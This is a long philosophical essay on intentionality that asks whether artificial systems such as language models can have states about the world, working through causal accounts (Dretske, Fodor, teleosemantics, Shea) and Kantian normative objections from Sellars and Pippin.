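# Whether artificial systems can have intentional content

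## What it is for a state to be about something

In philosophy, intentionality is the property of being about or directed at something. For example, a person who looks at a tree may believe that it is forty years old. That belief is about the tree, and it can be false. The number of rings in the tree increases with its age, because a tree usually adds one ring a year.

A tree's ring count sometimes differs from its age. Sheppard's *Ring-Growth Anomalies* shows samples of wood in which a tree grew no ring in some year over part of its trunk, and others with an extra band. NIST's *How Do You Measure the Age of a Tree?* therefore advises comparing a sample with others from the surrounding area. Although specialists call an extra band a "false" ring, any mistake about the tree's age is made by the person who counts forty-one bands and concludes that the tree was forty-one, not by the tree.

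In *The Metaphysics of Information*, the philosopher Fred Dretske distinguishes information from representation. A tree's rings carry information about its age. Information has to be true, so false information is not a kind of information, just as a decoy duck is not a kind of duck. A representation can be false, however. If Judith claims that she was at home on the night of a crime, she has represented her whereabouts even if she was somewhere else.

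The content of a state is what the state represents as being so, and it determines when the state is correct. The belief that a tree is forty years old is correct if the tree is forty and incorrect otherwise. Any account of content has to allow for misrepresentation, which is representing something as being a way it is not. This is harder than it seems, because if a state were simply about whatever produced it, it would always be correct.

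Two thoughts can be about the same tree and differ in content. A woman may believe that the oak by the gate is forty years old without believing that the oak her grandfather planted is forty, because she doesn't know they are the same oak. Gottlob Frege raised this puzzle in 1892, and philosophers usually illustrate it with "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", two names for Venus.

Franz Brentano posed the modern problem in 1874, when he wrote that every mental phenomenon has a "direction toward an object" and that no physical phenomenon has anything like it. In a 1911 appendix, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intentionality* reproduces, he noted that if one thing is larger than another, or one event causes another, both exist. But when someone thinks of something, "the object of his thinking need not exist at all". A person can search a wood for a forty-year-old oak that isn't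 there. Brentano wondered whether thinking of something was a relation at all, and suggested calling it "quasi-relational". Covariation can't be the whole explanation, because people can think about a tree that never existed, and no ring count can covary with such a tree.

(Intentionality is not the same as intending to act. An intention to plant an oak is about an oak, and so is a fear of oaks or a memory of one.)

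Brentano thought that only minds had intentionality, the property of being about something. Sentences are a difficulty for this view. A sign that reads "Planted in 1986" can be about a tree, and can be false, yet the sign has no mind. The common reply is that the sign has derived intentionality, meaning that it is about the tree only because people use and interpret its words in a certain way. Original intentionality is aboutness that a thing has in its own right, as people's thoughts seem to. Daniel Dennett rejected any sharp distinction between the two, arguing that the "original" kind is also derived, because natural selection produced it.

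Most of the disagreement about artificial systems concerns original intentionality. A chatbot produces English sentences, and readers take them to be about oaks or tax law, much as they take a sign on a tree to be about the tree. It is much less clear whether anything in the system would be about oaks without those readers.

### Causal and normative accounts

A causal account explains content by causal, informational, structural or historical facts, without assuming norms of reasoning. On such an account, a state of someone's brain might be about oaks because oaks reliably cause it, or because earlier states of that kind helped the person's ancestors deal with oaks. Dretske, Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan developed well-known versions. The strongest reason for the approach is that it fits minds into nature. People consist of physical parts, and a single atom is not about anything, so if people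 have thoughts, some arrangement of physical facts is presumably enough for having them. W. V. Quine thought one must either accept talk of beliefs as indispensable and give up the view that everything is physical, or keep that view and treat such talk as baseless. A successful causal account would remove the need to choose. However, as Crane (1998) explains in *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, these theories model content on natural signs, as when smoke means fire, and have had great trouble extending that model to misrepresentation.

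A normative account holds that having content consists, at least partly, in being subject to standards of correct judgment or inference. The idea descends from Kant. Brandom (2006), in *Kantian Lessons about Mind, Meaning, and Rationality*, reads him as holding that thinkers are responsible for their judgments, and that a judgment is about whatever determines whether it is correct. The strongest reason for this approach is that it explains why anyone can assess a thought as correct or mistaken. Causes can explain how one visitor came to believe that the oak is forty years old and another that it is sixty, but nothing in either chain of causes marks one belief as correct and the other as mistaken. In John McDowell's version of the point, which Lynch (2017) examines at length in *Triangular Normativity?*, we can't make sense of a belief as directed towards the world unless we put it in a "normative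 context", where how things are determines whether it is right or wrong to hold it.

Both sides of the debate agree that beliefs are correct or incorrect. They disagree about whether this fact already brings in a norm, and there are decent reasons to doubt that it does. If "green" means green, then it is correct to apply the word only to green things. Some philosophers, called normativists, infer that a speaker ought to apply it only to green things. Their opponents answer that "correct" may only distinguish true applications from false ones, which leaves open what anybody ought to do. Normativists reply that correctness is normative by its nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009, revised December 2022) reports little consensus.

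Papineau (1999) offers causal theorists a way to handle the remaining "oughts". He argues that the rules of good judgment are mostly advice about how to reach the truth, like the advice to crossdate a wood sample before announcing a tree's age. People who want the right answer have reason to follow such advice, and it doesn't require a special kind of norm built into content.

Lynch finds a gap in McDowell's argument as well. Even if the world settles whether a belief is correct, it doesn't follow that the relation between the belief and the world is of a special normative kind that excludes causal relations. The standards of correctness could come from somewhere else. Donald Davidson thought they came from communication: a person's dealings with trees are entirely causal, and dealing with other speakers turns his reactions to trees into beliefs that can be right or wrong. Lynch doesn't think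 Davidson's proposal works, and takes its failure as a reason to suspect that McDowell was right after all. Still, the step from "beliefs can be false" to "causal accounts fail" needs another premise. A common candidate is that a thinker must be able to recognise the standard that applies to its thoughts. This demands much more than the possibility of error, and whether we accept it matters a good deal when the thinker is a machine.

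### Consciousness, intelligence and useful description

Whether a system's states have content is a different question from whether the system is conscious. A state is conscious, in the sense relevant here, if there is something it is like to be in it. The belief that five is a prime number is about something, though holding it may feel like very little. Philosophers disagree over whether pain, which is plainly felt, is about anything. Most philosophers of mind accept that explaining aboutness would not by itself explain experience. A minority hold that aboutness derives from conscious experience, and they will want to know whether a machine is conscious before discussing what its states are about.

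Intelligence comes apart from content too. Ned Block imagined a machine, now usually called Blockhead, whose programmers had stored in advance a good answer to anything that a questioner might ask. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, report a consensus among philosophers that such a machine would not be intelligent, however well it conversed, because it only looks its answers up. Yet its answers would be about things in the derived sense, since its programmers wrote them to be. In the other direction, a very simple animal might have a few states with original content and very little intelligence. (Millière and Buckner think that language models are more than Blockheads, though they treat the suspicion as the hypothesis to beat.)

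Describing something as having beliefs can also be useful when it is doubtful that it has any. A person playing against a chess program will often predict its moves best by supposing that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen. Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. Its success is some evidence that the description fits a real pattern in the program, because a description that fitted nothing would be unlikely to keep yielding good predictions. It is weak evidence about whether the program has original content, since the same description might work for systems with very different internal workings.

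### How a language model works

A language model is a program that computes which piece of text is likely to follow a given stretch of text. These pieces, called tokens, may be whole words or fragments of words. GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". Tokens need not match units of meaning, so a single token is often a poor candidate for having content.

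The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through many layers of computation. In the usual design, the transformer, a mechanism called self-attention lets the result at each position depend on the other tokens the model is processing, so the vector for "it" can come to reflect which earlier word "it" stands for. The model's activations are the numerical states of its internal units while it processes an input. They change with every input, whereas the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it computes each layer from the last, normally stay fixed after training. When philosophers ask whether something inside a model is about the world, they mostly mean its activations.

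Training sets the model's parameters. Engineers give the model a passage from a large body of text, such as "The cat is on the", and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that did follow, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The procedure repeats this many times. Meta trained its Llama 2 model on 2 trillion tokens, according to Millière and Buckner. To produce text, the program uses the model's probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the passage and runs the model again.

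Training a model to predict text does not directly reward truth, since predicting a false sentence in the training text counts as much as predicting a true one. It may still reward truth indirectly, because much of what people write depends on how things are, and a model that captured some of that dependence would predict the text better.

Developers then train the model further. In one method, people compare several replies to the same request, and training makes the kind they preferred more likely. Often a second model, trained on such comparisons, scores the replies. In another method, the model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass tests, and training strengthens whatever led to successful attempts.

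Many current models take in more than text. Part of the network turns images into vectors, which the model processes together with the vectors for words. To use a tool, the model produces a request in a fixed format, such as a search query or a few lines of code. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model processes next. A model with a camera feed or a search engine therefore has causal connections to the present state of the world that a model working only from its training text lacks.

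### Three questions to ask of any system

It is fairly easy to say what makes a car's fuel gauge about the level of petrol. The needle moves with that level, and the manufacturer put it there for drivers to read. Several things might make a model's activations about something, including their causes in the training text, how they are organised in relation to one another, what training shaped them to do, and how people use the output.

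One way to work out what a state is about is to ask what would make it wrong. A gauge is wrong when it reads "full" and the tank is empty. Error is harder to identify in a language model. Suppose a model completes "The oak by the gate is" with "forty years old", but the oak is sixty. The model has misrepresented the tree's age if the state behind those words represents that age, but there may be no error if the state represents only what people tend to write after such a phrase.

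When the gauge is wrong, it fails by the standard of the driver and the manufacturer, and it has no standard of its own. Dretske thought the same of computers. He wrote that a computer's operation need not change even if everything that passes through it is false, whereas animals need to get things right. Training complicates this, since a wrong answer on a checkable task does change the model's parameters. But the standards used in training come from people. Developers choose the checker's standard, raters supply their own preferences, and next-token training rewards predicting text that people wrote. Whether any of these can become the system's own standard is a separate question. Davidson's example, which Lynch quotes, is a sunflower that turns towards an artificial light as if it were the sun. Davidson allowed that we can call this a mistake, but the sunflower cannot think that it has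 made one, and he would not credit it with a belief. A causal theorist will ask why being wrong should require the ability to notice it.

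## The frog's fly detector and causal accounts of content

A frog catches flies by snapping at them with its tongue. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1968, first published in 1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues describe how the frog hunts on land by sight, with eyes that do not follow prey as human eyes do. In a passage quoted in NYU's *Perception Lecture Notes*, they report that a frog will starve surrounded by food if none of it moves. It will also leap at almost anything that is the size of an insect and moves like one, such as a rolling pellet.

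The researchers found four types of neuron that responded to different things in front of the frog's eye, and they were tempted to call one type "bug perceivers". In their description, reproduced in Active Archives' *A system for detecting an accessible bug*, the cell responds best when a small dark object enters the area it covers, stops there, and then moves about intermittently. Changes in the lighting make no difference, and a moving background of grass and flowers alone produces no response.

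Suppose a pellet sets off the detector and the frog snaps at it. If the detector's firing represents a fly, the frog has misrepresented the pellet. If it represents food, the frog has still misrepresented the pellet, though it would not misrepresent a small edible moth. If it represents something small, dark and moving, the frog has made no error, because the pellet is all three. A causal account of content should explain which of these contents the firing has, and why.

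### Dretske's condition and the disjunction problem

The crudest causal account is that a state represents whatever causes it. Both flies and pellets cause the frog's detector to fire, so on this account its firing represents "flies or pellets", and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no mistake. Jerry Fodor made this difficulty famous as the disjunction problem (a disjunction is a statement with "or" in it).

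Dretske started from a stricter relation, which he called indication. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives it, an event of type R indicates a condition C if and only if, under certain background conditions,

$$P(C \mid R) = 1.$$

An event R indicates a condition C if C is certain given that R happens. A doorbell's ringing indicates that somebody is at the door if, in that neighbourhood, it rings only when somebody is there. If squirrels started ringing doorbells there, the ringing would no longer indicate that somebody was at the door.

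Let R be the firing of the frog's detector, and suppose that flies cause 95 of every hundred firings and pellets cause the other five. R indicates a condition if and only if that condition is always present when R occurs. Since $P(\text{fly} \mid R) = 0.95$, R does not indicate a fly, but since $P(\text{fly or pellet} \mid R) = 1$, it does indicate a fly or a pellet. If R represents what it indicates, then it can never be wrong. If a probability of 0.95 were enough, R would indicate a fly, but it would still indicate a fly or a pellet, because a disjunction is never less probable than either of its parts. The probabilities therefore give no reason to favour the narrower content.

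Dretske knew that indication could not be the whole of representation. One of his early proposals was that a state gets its content during a period of learning, so that what sets it off afterwards can be an error. Fodor objected that a pellet would have set off the state during the learning period as well, if one had happened to come by. So it is unclear why the creature should have learned "fly" rather than "fly or pellet". A teacher's intentions might settle the matter, but an intention already has content, which is what the theory is supposed to explain. (Nobody teaches a frog to snap at flies anyway.)

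### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution compares the causes of a state with one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, his theory has three conditions. Applied to R and flies, they are:

1. It is a law that flies cause R.
2. If anything else causes R, it does so only because flies do, and flies do not cause R only because that other thing does.
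3. This dependence holds at a single time, and is not a matter of what came first.

The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A dog salivates at a bell because food made it salivate earlier, but nobody wants to conclude that salivating means food.

The theory works quite well for a person who glimpses a pellet and thinks "fly". If flies stopped prompting that thought in her, pellets would stop prompting it too, because a pellet prompts it only by passing for a fly. If better glasses stopped pellets from prompting it, flies still would. The pellets' effect on her depends on the flies' effect, but not the reverse, so the thought means fly, and she is mistaken when a pellet prompts it.

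Fodor's conditions give a different result for the frog. If all flies became large and pale, they would no longer cause R, but pellets still would, so the connection between pellets and R does not depend on the one between flies and R. Both depend on a third law, that small dark moving things cause R. By Fodor's conditions, then, R seems to mean small dark moving thing, and responding to a pellet is not an error. The same reasoning can be taken further, because small dark moving things cause R only through patterns of light on the retina. If they always did so through a single pattern, R would mean that pattern. If there are many patterns, there may be no law on which all the others depend, in which case R means nothing.

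Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa raised two further objections. First, a microelectrode in the frog's brain could presumably set off R whether or not flies could, which violates the second condition. Second, it is puzzling why one physical cause of a brain event should depend on another in the way the theory requires. The case of the person with the pellet is easy to explain, because her thought means fly and she mistook the pellet for one, but this explanation assumes the meaning that the theory was supposed to explain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, no way of picking out the right causes has won general agreement.

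### What the detector was selected for

Another way to allow for error is to ask what the detector is for. A pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, which is why doctors can call it defective. On the usual historical explanation, a thing's function is what things of its type were selected for. In 1986 Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, even if it fails to indicate it on a given occasion. Theories of this kind are called teleosemantics.

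Dretske found a problem in his own proposal. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down to sediment without oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held above them can lead them up to their deaths. This looks like a natural case of misrepresentation if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen. But we could equally say that their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, in which case they worked perfectly. For a time Dretske held that only creatures that can learn new ways of detecting the same thing have determinate contents, which would have excluded a frog's innate detector. He later dropped this requirement, except for the kind of content that explains behaviour.

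Fodor turned the problem into a general objection. If flies and small dark moving things always coincided where frogs evolved, then snapping at one was as useful as snapping at the other, and natural selection could not have favoured one description over the other. The standard reply is that selection depends on causes. A heart always thumps when it pumps, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so the heart's function is to pump. This reply shows that two properties can coincide without having an equal claim to be the function. In the frog's case, however, both properties contributed to survival. Ancestral frogs got food by detecting small dark moving things, and they would not have benefited if those things had contained no nourishment.

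Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander resolve this in opposite ways. Millikan looks at the system that uses a representation, which she calls its consumer. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates the idea with monkeys that respond to another monkey's call. The call is true if the responders' behaviour suits the circumstances. In the frog, the consumer is the system that controls catching prey. Millikan finds the content of R by asking what had to be true on past occasions for that system to do what it was selected for. There had to be food where the frog snapped, so R represents frog food, and a frog that snaps at a pellet is in error. R need not be reliable, as long as snapping caught food often enough for the system to persist.

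Critics object that too many conditions had to hold for R to help the frog. Frogs also needed gravity and oxygen, and it helped if the fly carried no infection and no crow stood nearby. Millikan can exclude gravity and oxygen, because they were present whether or not R occurred and content includes only what varies with the representation, but the absence of a crow is harder to exclude. Paul Pietroski invented a more worrying case. Creatures called kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so each morning they climb a hill to look at red things, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the brain state therefore represents the absence of snorf and not red, even though a kimu may never have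 seen a snorf and would approach a group of them gathered around a red flag. Millikan accepts this result. She points out that animals can't see whether something is nutritious, so if they could represent only what affects their senses, no tortoise could think of food as food.

Neander looks instead at the system that produces the representation. On her view, as Collier summarises it in *Seeing Past Causes*, a non-conceptual state has the content F if and only if it has the function of being caused by F. No frog's visual system has ever responded to nutritional value as such, so natural selection cannot have favoured that response. It did favour a response to small, dark, moving things, because these were often edible. So R represents something small, dark and moving, and does not misrepresent the pellet. Errors are still possible, since a frog with a damaged thalamus will snap at an experimenter's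 hand or at its own limbs. Neander can also explain why R isn't about the frog's retina. The visual system was selected for responding to patterns of light only as a means of responding to the objects that reflect it.

I expect a physiologist would prefer Neander's answer. In *Content is pragmatic*, Egan (2020) discusses Neander's later work on toads and notes that certain cells in a toad's brain respond to moving wormlike shapes whether or not they are edible, and don't respond to food that looks different. Egan takes this to show that "moving wormlike stimulus" describes what the cells respond to better than "toad food" does. Millikan's answer better explains why frogs snap. Nicholas Agar combined the two and proposed "small, dark, moving food". Papineau and Daniel Dennett think that there may be no single right answer for an animal this simple, and that this doesn't matter much. That seems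 sensible for frogs, but the lack of a single answer would be a serious problem for people, because believing that something is a fly differs from believing that it is small and dark, and a theory of content has to distinguish these beliefs.

### Shea's account

Nicholas Shea tries to settle the matter by looking at how a system manages to do its job. His account starts with the notion of a task function, which Egan presents using Shea's definitions. An outcome is a task function of a system if the system produces it robustly, across a range of inputs and circumstances, and for the right kind of reason. The system may produce the outcome because it contributed to the system's evolutionary success, because the system learned to produce it through feedback, because it helps an organism stay alive, or because someone designed the system to produce it. Getting food is a task function of the frog.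 Since learning and design both count, the definition doesn't restrict task functions to living things.

The second part is a relation between the system's internal states and the world that the system can exploit to perform the task. One such relation is correlation, like that between the frog's detector and prey. Another is structural correspondence, like that between a map and a town. Place cells in a rat's hippocampus fire when the rat is in particular locations, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to fire together. If the rat uses this pattern to work out routes, then two cells firing together represents that two places are close. The internal states must also take part in a computation that is crucial to performing the task.

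A system can have a task function without having representations. After an experimenter destroys its brain, a frog can still wipe an irritant off many parts of its body, and with more than one limb. Shea (2021), replying to reviewers of his book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, allows that this looks like a robust outcome. But if the frog has only direct connections from skin to muscle, it achieves the outcome without representing anything.

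For the intact frog and its detector, Shea's answer is that R has the content "nutritious flying object". The correlation between R and little black things helps to explain how frogs get fed only if we add that little black things tend to be nutritious. The correlation between R and nutritious flying objects explains it without that further fact, so Shea holds that this correlation determines R's content.

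Egan objects that this is a fact about explanations and not about frogs. Flies, small dark moving things and nutritious flying objects all cause R, and the frog exploits all three correlations equally. The third gives a neater explanation once a theorist has described the task as getting nutrients, but in a naturalistic theory, what a frog represents can't depend on a theorist's taste for neatness. Shea replies that explanatory relations are objective, and that other sciences take this for granted too. This doesn't quite answer the objection, because Egan agrees that the correlations are objective and objects that there are too many of them.

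Egan concludes that content is a convenient gloss on facts about correlation and function, and that cognitive science could explain the frog's success without it. Shea thinks that anyone who accepts those facts has already accepted representation, whether or not they call it that. At a minimum, facts about causes and history narrow down what R could represent, though they may not leave only one candidate.

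### Swampman

Donald Davidson's 1987 Swampman example shows an odd consequence of each of these historical theories. Lightning strikes a swamp, and by coincidence particles form an exact physical duplicate of Davidson. The duplicate, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house and talks philosophy with Davidson's friends, who notice no difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on a standard teleosemantic theory his brain states have no functions and no content, and he has no beliefs about anything. A frog that arose in the same way would catch flies as well as any other frog, but on such a theory its detector would represent nothing.

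Many people find it hard to accept that Swampman has no thoughts. Dretske tried to weaken their intuition by imagining that a storm in a junkyard assembles a duplicate of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the amount of petrol in the "tank". It would be a mistake to call the gauge broken, because nobody made it to do anything. Dretske suggested that crediting Swampman with thoughts may be just as mistaken.

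Millikan and Neander question whether the intuition about Swampman matters. People in 1700 would have wrongly called a liquid "water" if it looked and tasted like water but was not H₂O. Similarly, Swampman's states might look like beliefs but lack the underlying nature that beliefs turn out to have. If the best theory of actual beliefs makes them depend on history, an imaginary case is poor evidence against it. This defence is reasonable, but it depends on the theory explaining actual beliefs well, which nobody has yet shown in detail.

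Consciousness makes the objection harder to dismiss. If what someone experiences at a moment depends only on the state of their body at that moment, Swampman can have a sensation of red as soon as he exists. It would then seem to him that he is seeing something red, and that experience is presumably about something. Dretske avoided the difficulty by making experience depend on content, so that Swampman has neither. On Shea's account, Swampman has no task functions when he appears, but he can acquire some as he learns and keeps himself alive, so he need not lack content for long.

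### A standard the frog cannot recognise

If Millikan is right that a frog misrepresents a pellet when it snaps at it, a philosopher in Kant's tradition can accept the biology and still deny that the frog has thought anything false. Evolution explains why the detector exists, which gives us a standard by which its firing at a pellet is a failure, but the frog does not grasp that standard. It cannot wonder whether the pellet was really a fly, or change its mind. In this respect it is like Davidson's sunflower turning towards a lamp. If Brandom is right that Kant took thinkers to be responsible for their judgments, the frog has made no judgment for which it could be responsible.

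The complaint depends on a difference between two kinds of norm. Something meets a functional norm when it does what it was selected to do, and hearts and pineal glands are subject to norms of this kind. A recognised norm is one that a thinker can use to assess and correct its own states. Defenders of teleosemantics agree that functional norms are only descriptive, so a gland's having a function does not imply that anything ought to happen. Shea is especially clear that "success" in his theory is not praise, since correct representations can help someone stab a person in the heart as well as catch a falling child.

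The kimu example strengthens the complaint. On Millikan's theory, the standard of correctness for a kimu's brain state concerns snorf, which the kimu may know nothing about. If someone showed it a snorf beside a red flag, it would have no reason to think it had made a mistake. Neander's theory fits the kimu's own sensitivities better, since its standard concerns red. But a kimu need not recognise that standard either, so choosing a different causal theory does not remove the difficulty.

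Teleosemanticists reply that recognition belongs to reflective thought and that content as such doesn't require it. Teleological theories are meant to explain how a state can represent anything at all. Explaining how someone understands or assesses what a state represents is a further task, which presupposes that there are states with content. A related argument is that requiring recognition leads to a regress. To recognise that R is wrong about a pellet, a creature would apparently need a second state that represents R, or the pellet, correctly. If that second state had content only because the creature recognised a standard for it, the creature would need a third state, and so on. So if any states have content, some must have it without such recognition.

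In *Some Thoughts on Millikan's Varieties of Meaning*, DeLancey reports Millikan's related idea that becoming aware of a purpose does not change it. Breathing, for example, did the same job before anyone knew what it was for. This is less obviously true of belief, because a person who realises that her evidence for a belief is bad will often give the belief up.

A Kantian can resist the regress by denying that recognition is a second state added to the first. Perhaps judging that something is a fly already involves being able to treat that judgment as open to question. This may well be true of judging, but it shows at most that the firing of the frog's detector is not a judgment. Few defenders of teleosemantics would dispute that, and the detector could still represent something.

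It remains open whether human thought gets its content in the same way as the frog's detector, with reflection added later, or whether answering to reasons changes what the content is. Shea set out to explain only the simpler kind, the content of states inside a system that nobody consciously entertains. He allows that norms of justification and reason-giving may affect the contents of conscious, verbally expressed thoughts, and he is "genuinely unsure" whether his account could extend to those thoughts.

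## Sellars's computer and Pippin's objection

Immanuel Kant would not have said that a frog judges when it snaps at whatever sets off its detector. Philosophers who doubt that a machine could judge anything often rely on the account of judging in his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised in 1787). But in 1970 Wilfrid Sellars, who admired Kant and thought that minds belong to nature, compared Kant's thinker to a computer and suggested that Kant had left open whether a thinker is a mechanism. Robert Pippin answered in 1987 that a mere mechanism could not make a judgment.

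### Kant on judging

Kant held that the mind has two basic powers, receptivity and spontaneity. Receptivity, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant* explains, is the mind's capacity to be affected by something. Spontaneity is the mind's own activity in judging. A woman who picks up a stone does not choose to feel something hard and heavy in her hand. But she has to combine these feelings and the grey patch she sees into the experience of one stone, because they do not arrive already sorted into objects. A concept is a rule for combining them. Her concept of a body, for example, requires anything she counts as a body to take up space and keep other things out of it.

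To judge, in Kant's sense, is to take something to be so by bringing it under a concept. Kant contrasts this with association. Someone who has carried many stones comes to expect a feeling of pressure when she lifts one. If association were all she had, she could only say that when she carries a body, she feels weight. "The body is heavy" is about the body itself and can be true when nobody is carrying it. Kant gives a similar example about causes in the *Prolegomena* (1783), where "When the sun shines on the stone, it grows warm" describes only a sequence of events, while "The sun warms the stone" also explains why the stone grew warm.

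Kant adds that "the 'I think' must be able to accompany all my representations", a sentence central to Brink (2022), *Spontaneity and Teleology in Kant's Theory of Apperception*. He calls this self-consciousness apperception, and through it a thinker can recognise her representations as her own and as combined by her. If one person saw the sun and another felt the stone, neither could judge that the sun had warmed it, because one thinker has to have both representations and combine them.

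The words "must be able to" are important because they require only an ability. *Apercepción y sistemas causales* (Maraguat 2007) gives the example of someone who believes that the office manager has it in for him. He is thinking about the manager and may not be thinking about himself as a thinker. But he can make it explicit that he is the one who believes this and then ask whether he should. On Pippin's reading, this ability is part of having the belief. No second thought has to accompany the first, so the regress that worried teleosemanticists does not begin.

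### What the "I" leaves open

Descartes and his successors thought that self-consciousness shows what kind of thing a thinker is. The "I" is always the subject of my thoughts, and it seems to have no parts, so they concluded that the soul is a simple, lasting substance. Kant calls these arguments Paralogisms, meaning fallacies. I have to represent myself as one subject in order to think, but it does not follow that the thing that thinks is simple. He writes of "this I or he or it (the thing) which thinks", and says that we know it only through its thoughts.

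Kant imagines a row of elastic balls, each of which passes its whole motion to the next. A series of substances might pass on their thoughts in the same way, together with the consciousness of having had them. The last substance would remember all the earlier thoughts as its own, and its "I" would seem to refer to a single thing throughout. Kant claims only that self-consciousness could not rule this out.

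In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant is much stricter about what a person might turn out to be. He rejects the view, held by some philosophers, that people act freely whenever the causes of their actions lie inside them, in their own thoughts and desires. He replies that this would be no better than the freedom of a turnspit, a device for roasting meat that also moves by itself once someone has wound it up. He thinks it makes no difference if ideas drive the machinery instead of weights, and he calls a machine driven by ideas an *automaton spirituale*, or mental automaton, a term he takes from Leibniz. Real freedom would be a power to begin something without an earlier cause that determines what one does.

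The turnspit passage is about moral responsibility. Kant's texts offer evidence both for and against the view that judging that a stone is heavy also requires this sort of freedom. Maraguat quotes a passage near the end of the first *Critique* where Kant asks whether reason, when it tells us what to do, might be influenced by more remote causes, so that what we call freedom would turn out to be nature. Kant calls the question purely speculative and says we can leave it aside when deciding how to act.

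### The computer

Sellars took up the speculative question in his 1970 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, reprinted as Sellars (1974), *…This I or He or It (The Thing) which Thinks…*. O'Shea (2017) discusses the address in detail in *Thought, Freedom, and Embodiment in Kant and Sellars*. Sellars starts from Kant's view that we know that the self thinks, what it thinks, and that it must have some nature, but not what that nature is.

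Sellars then compares Kant's series of subjects with the materialist view that a person's thoughts are states of a system of particles that constantly loses and gains particles. If one "I" could run through a series of subjects, it could presumably also run through these changes. The thinker might then be the same as the living body. O'Shea stresses that this is Sellars's revision of Kant, not an interpretation of him. Kant thought we could know that the self is not a material substance.

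The suggestion runs into a difficulty. For Kant, every event in nature has an earlier cause, including the sensations and moods a person finds in herself. But when she judges, she is aware of doing something. If she is part of nature, it is hard to see how both can be true.

Sellars answers with the example of a computer that runs a logic program. The computer does nothing until somebody enters data or one of its sensors changes state. It then processes the data as its program specifies, which may include searching its memory for relevant information. The computer carries out the search itself, but it would not have done so without the input, and outside agents put the information into its memory. Sellars calls this relative spontaneity, meaning activity that follows a system's own principles but is started by outside causes. He describes it as a form of passivity, "though not sheer passivity".

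Sellars suggests that a person's awareness of her own judging does not rule out that her spontaneity is of this relative kind. She might be an *automaton spirituale*, a mind that applies concepts only "in response to challenges from without" and always from settled dispositions.

Even simple machines can have relative spontaneity. Kant's turnspit has some, since it turns in its own way once someone has wound it, but nobody thinks that it makes judgments. The comparison is meant to show that being set going from outside does not prevent something from thinking. It doesn't show that computers think, since a system can have relative spontaneity without thinking. Sellars explained separately what makes a system's dispositions conceptual, by appeal to the norms that govern the use of words.

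### A thinker that is not yet a person

Sellars also thought that an automaton of this kind would lack something people have. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant defines a thing as "that to which nothing can be imputed" and a person as a subject whose actions can be imputed to him. Sellars applies this definition to "the thing" in Kant's phrase, so a mechanism might think and still not be responsible for anything.

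It would lack a particular kind of practical reason. It could have desires, work out several ways of satisfying them, and take the one its desires favoured, but all its reasoning would serve ends it had not set for itself. A person can also act on a principle, which Sellars formulates roughly as the intention that any of us should do whatever promotes our common good. A man who finds a wallet, for example, may want both to keep the money and to be thanked for returning it. A mechanism with both desires would do whatever the stronger one favoured. If the man returns the wallet because that is what anyone ought to do, he acts for a reason the mechanism could not act on, even if it would also have returned the wallet.

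We are conscious of ourselves as able to act on principle, but Sellars allows that this consciousness might be an illusion. He ends on what he calls Kant's agnostic note, that philosophy can prove neither that we are autonomous in ourselves nor that we are not.

O'Shea reads Sellars as holding that theoretical thinking already takes place within some purpose, rather than in a thinking machine with a moral agent added. Sellars asks what a mind is looking for when it searches its memory for something relevant. The thing must be relevant to something, so the mind must have some purpose. On this reading, the first *Critique* leaves that purpose out in order to study thinking by itself, and the automaton is what remains of a person when we ignore her purposes. Perhaps nothing could be only that. Maraguat takes the automaton more literally, as something Sellars thinks we might really be.

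### Pippin's argument

Pippin's essay "Kant on the Spontaneity of Mind" is mostly a reply to Sellars. With Kant's stone as the example, Pippin's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. To judge that the sun warmed the stone, I must take the two to be connected in that way. It is not enough that a thought of one follows a thought of the other.
2. To take them to be so connected, I must be able to decide whether they are.
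3. If causes simply push me into representing the connection, I have decided nothing, and so I have not taken it to hold.
4. In a merely causal system, causes simply push the system into every representation it has.
5. So the states of a merely causal system are not judgments or claims to knowledge, even when they are true.

Since people do make judgments, Pippin concludes that we can't regard ourselves as merely causal systems. He applies this even to what Kant calls noumena, things as they are apart from how they appear to us in space and time. If we turned out to be causal systems at that level, our beliefs might match reality perfectly but would still not be claims to know anything. Pippin says Kant should not have been willing to leave open whether we are such systems.

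Sellars would have accepted the first step. He wrote in 1956 that when we call an experience a case of seeing that something is so, we not only describe the experience but also attribute a claim to it and endorse that claim. Maraguat finds it ironic that Pippin's Kant sounds so much like Sellars here. Both would deny that a state represents something just because that thing caused it. A punchbag swings when someone hits it, but the swing is not the bag's representation of the punch. In *The Pittsburgh Kantians*, Browning (2024) says that Sellars's central insight was that judgment and knowledge are normative, and that his followers read Kant on this basis.

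Pippin grants that the states of a causal system can have truth conditions, and so can be true or false, which is a large part of what Millikan and Shea set out to explain. But he argues that truth conditions alone do not make a state an experience or a piece of knowledge, because nobody has yet taken anything to be so. On this view, a machine could have states that are true or false of the stone without judging anything about it.

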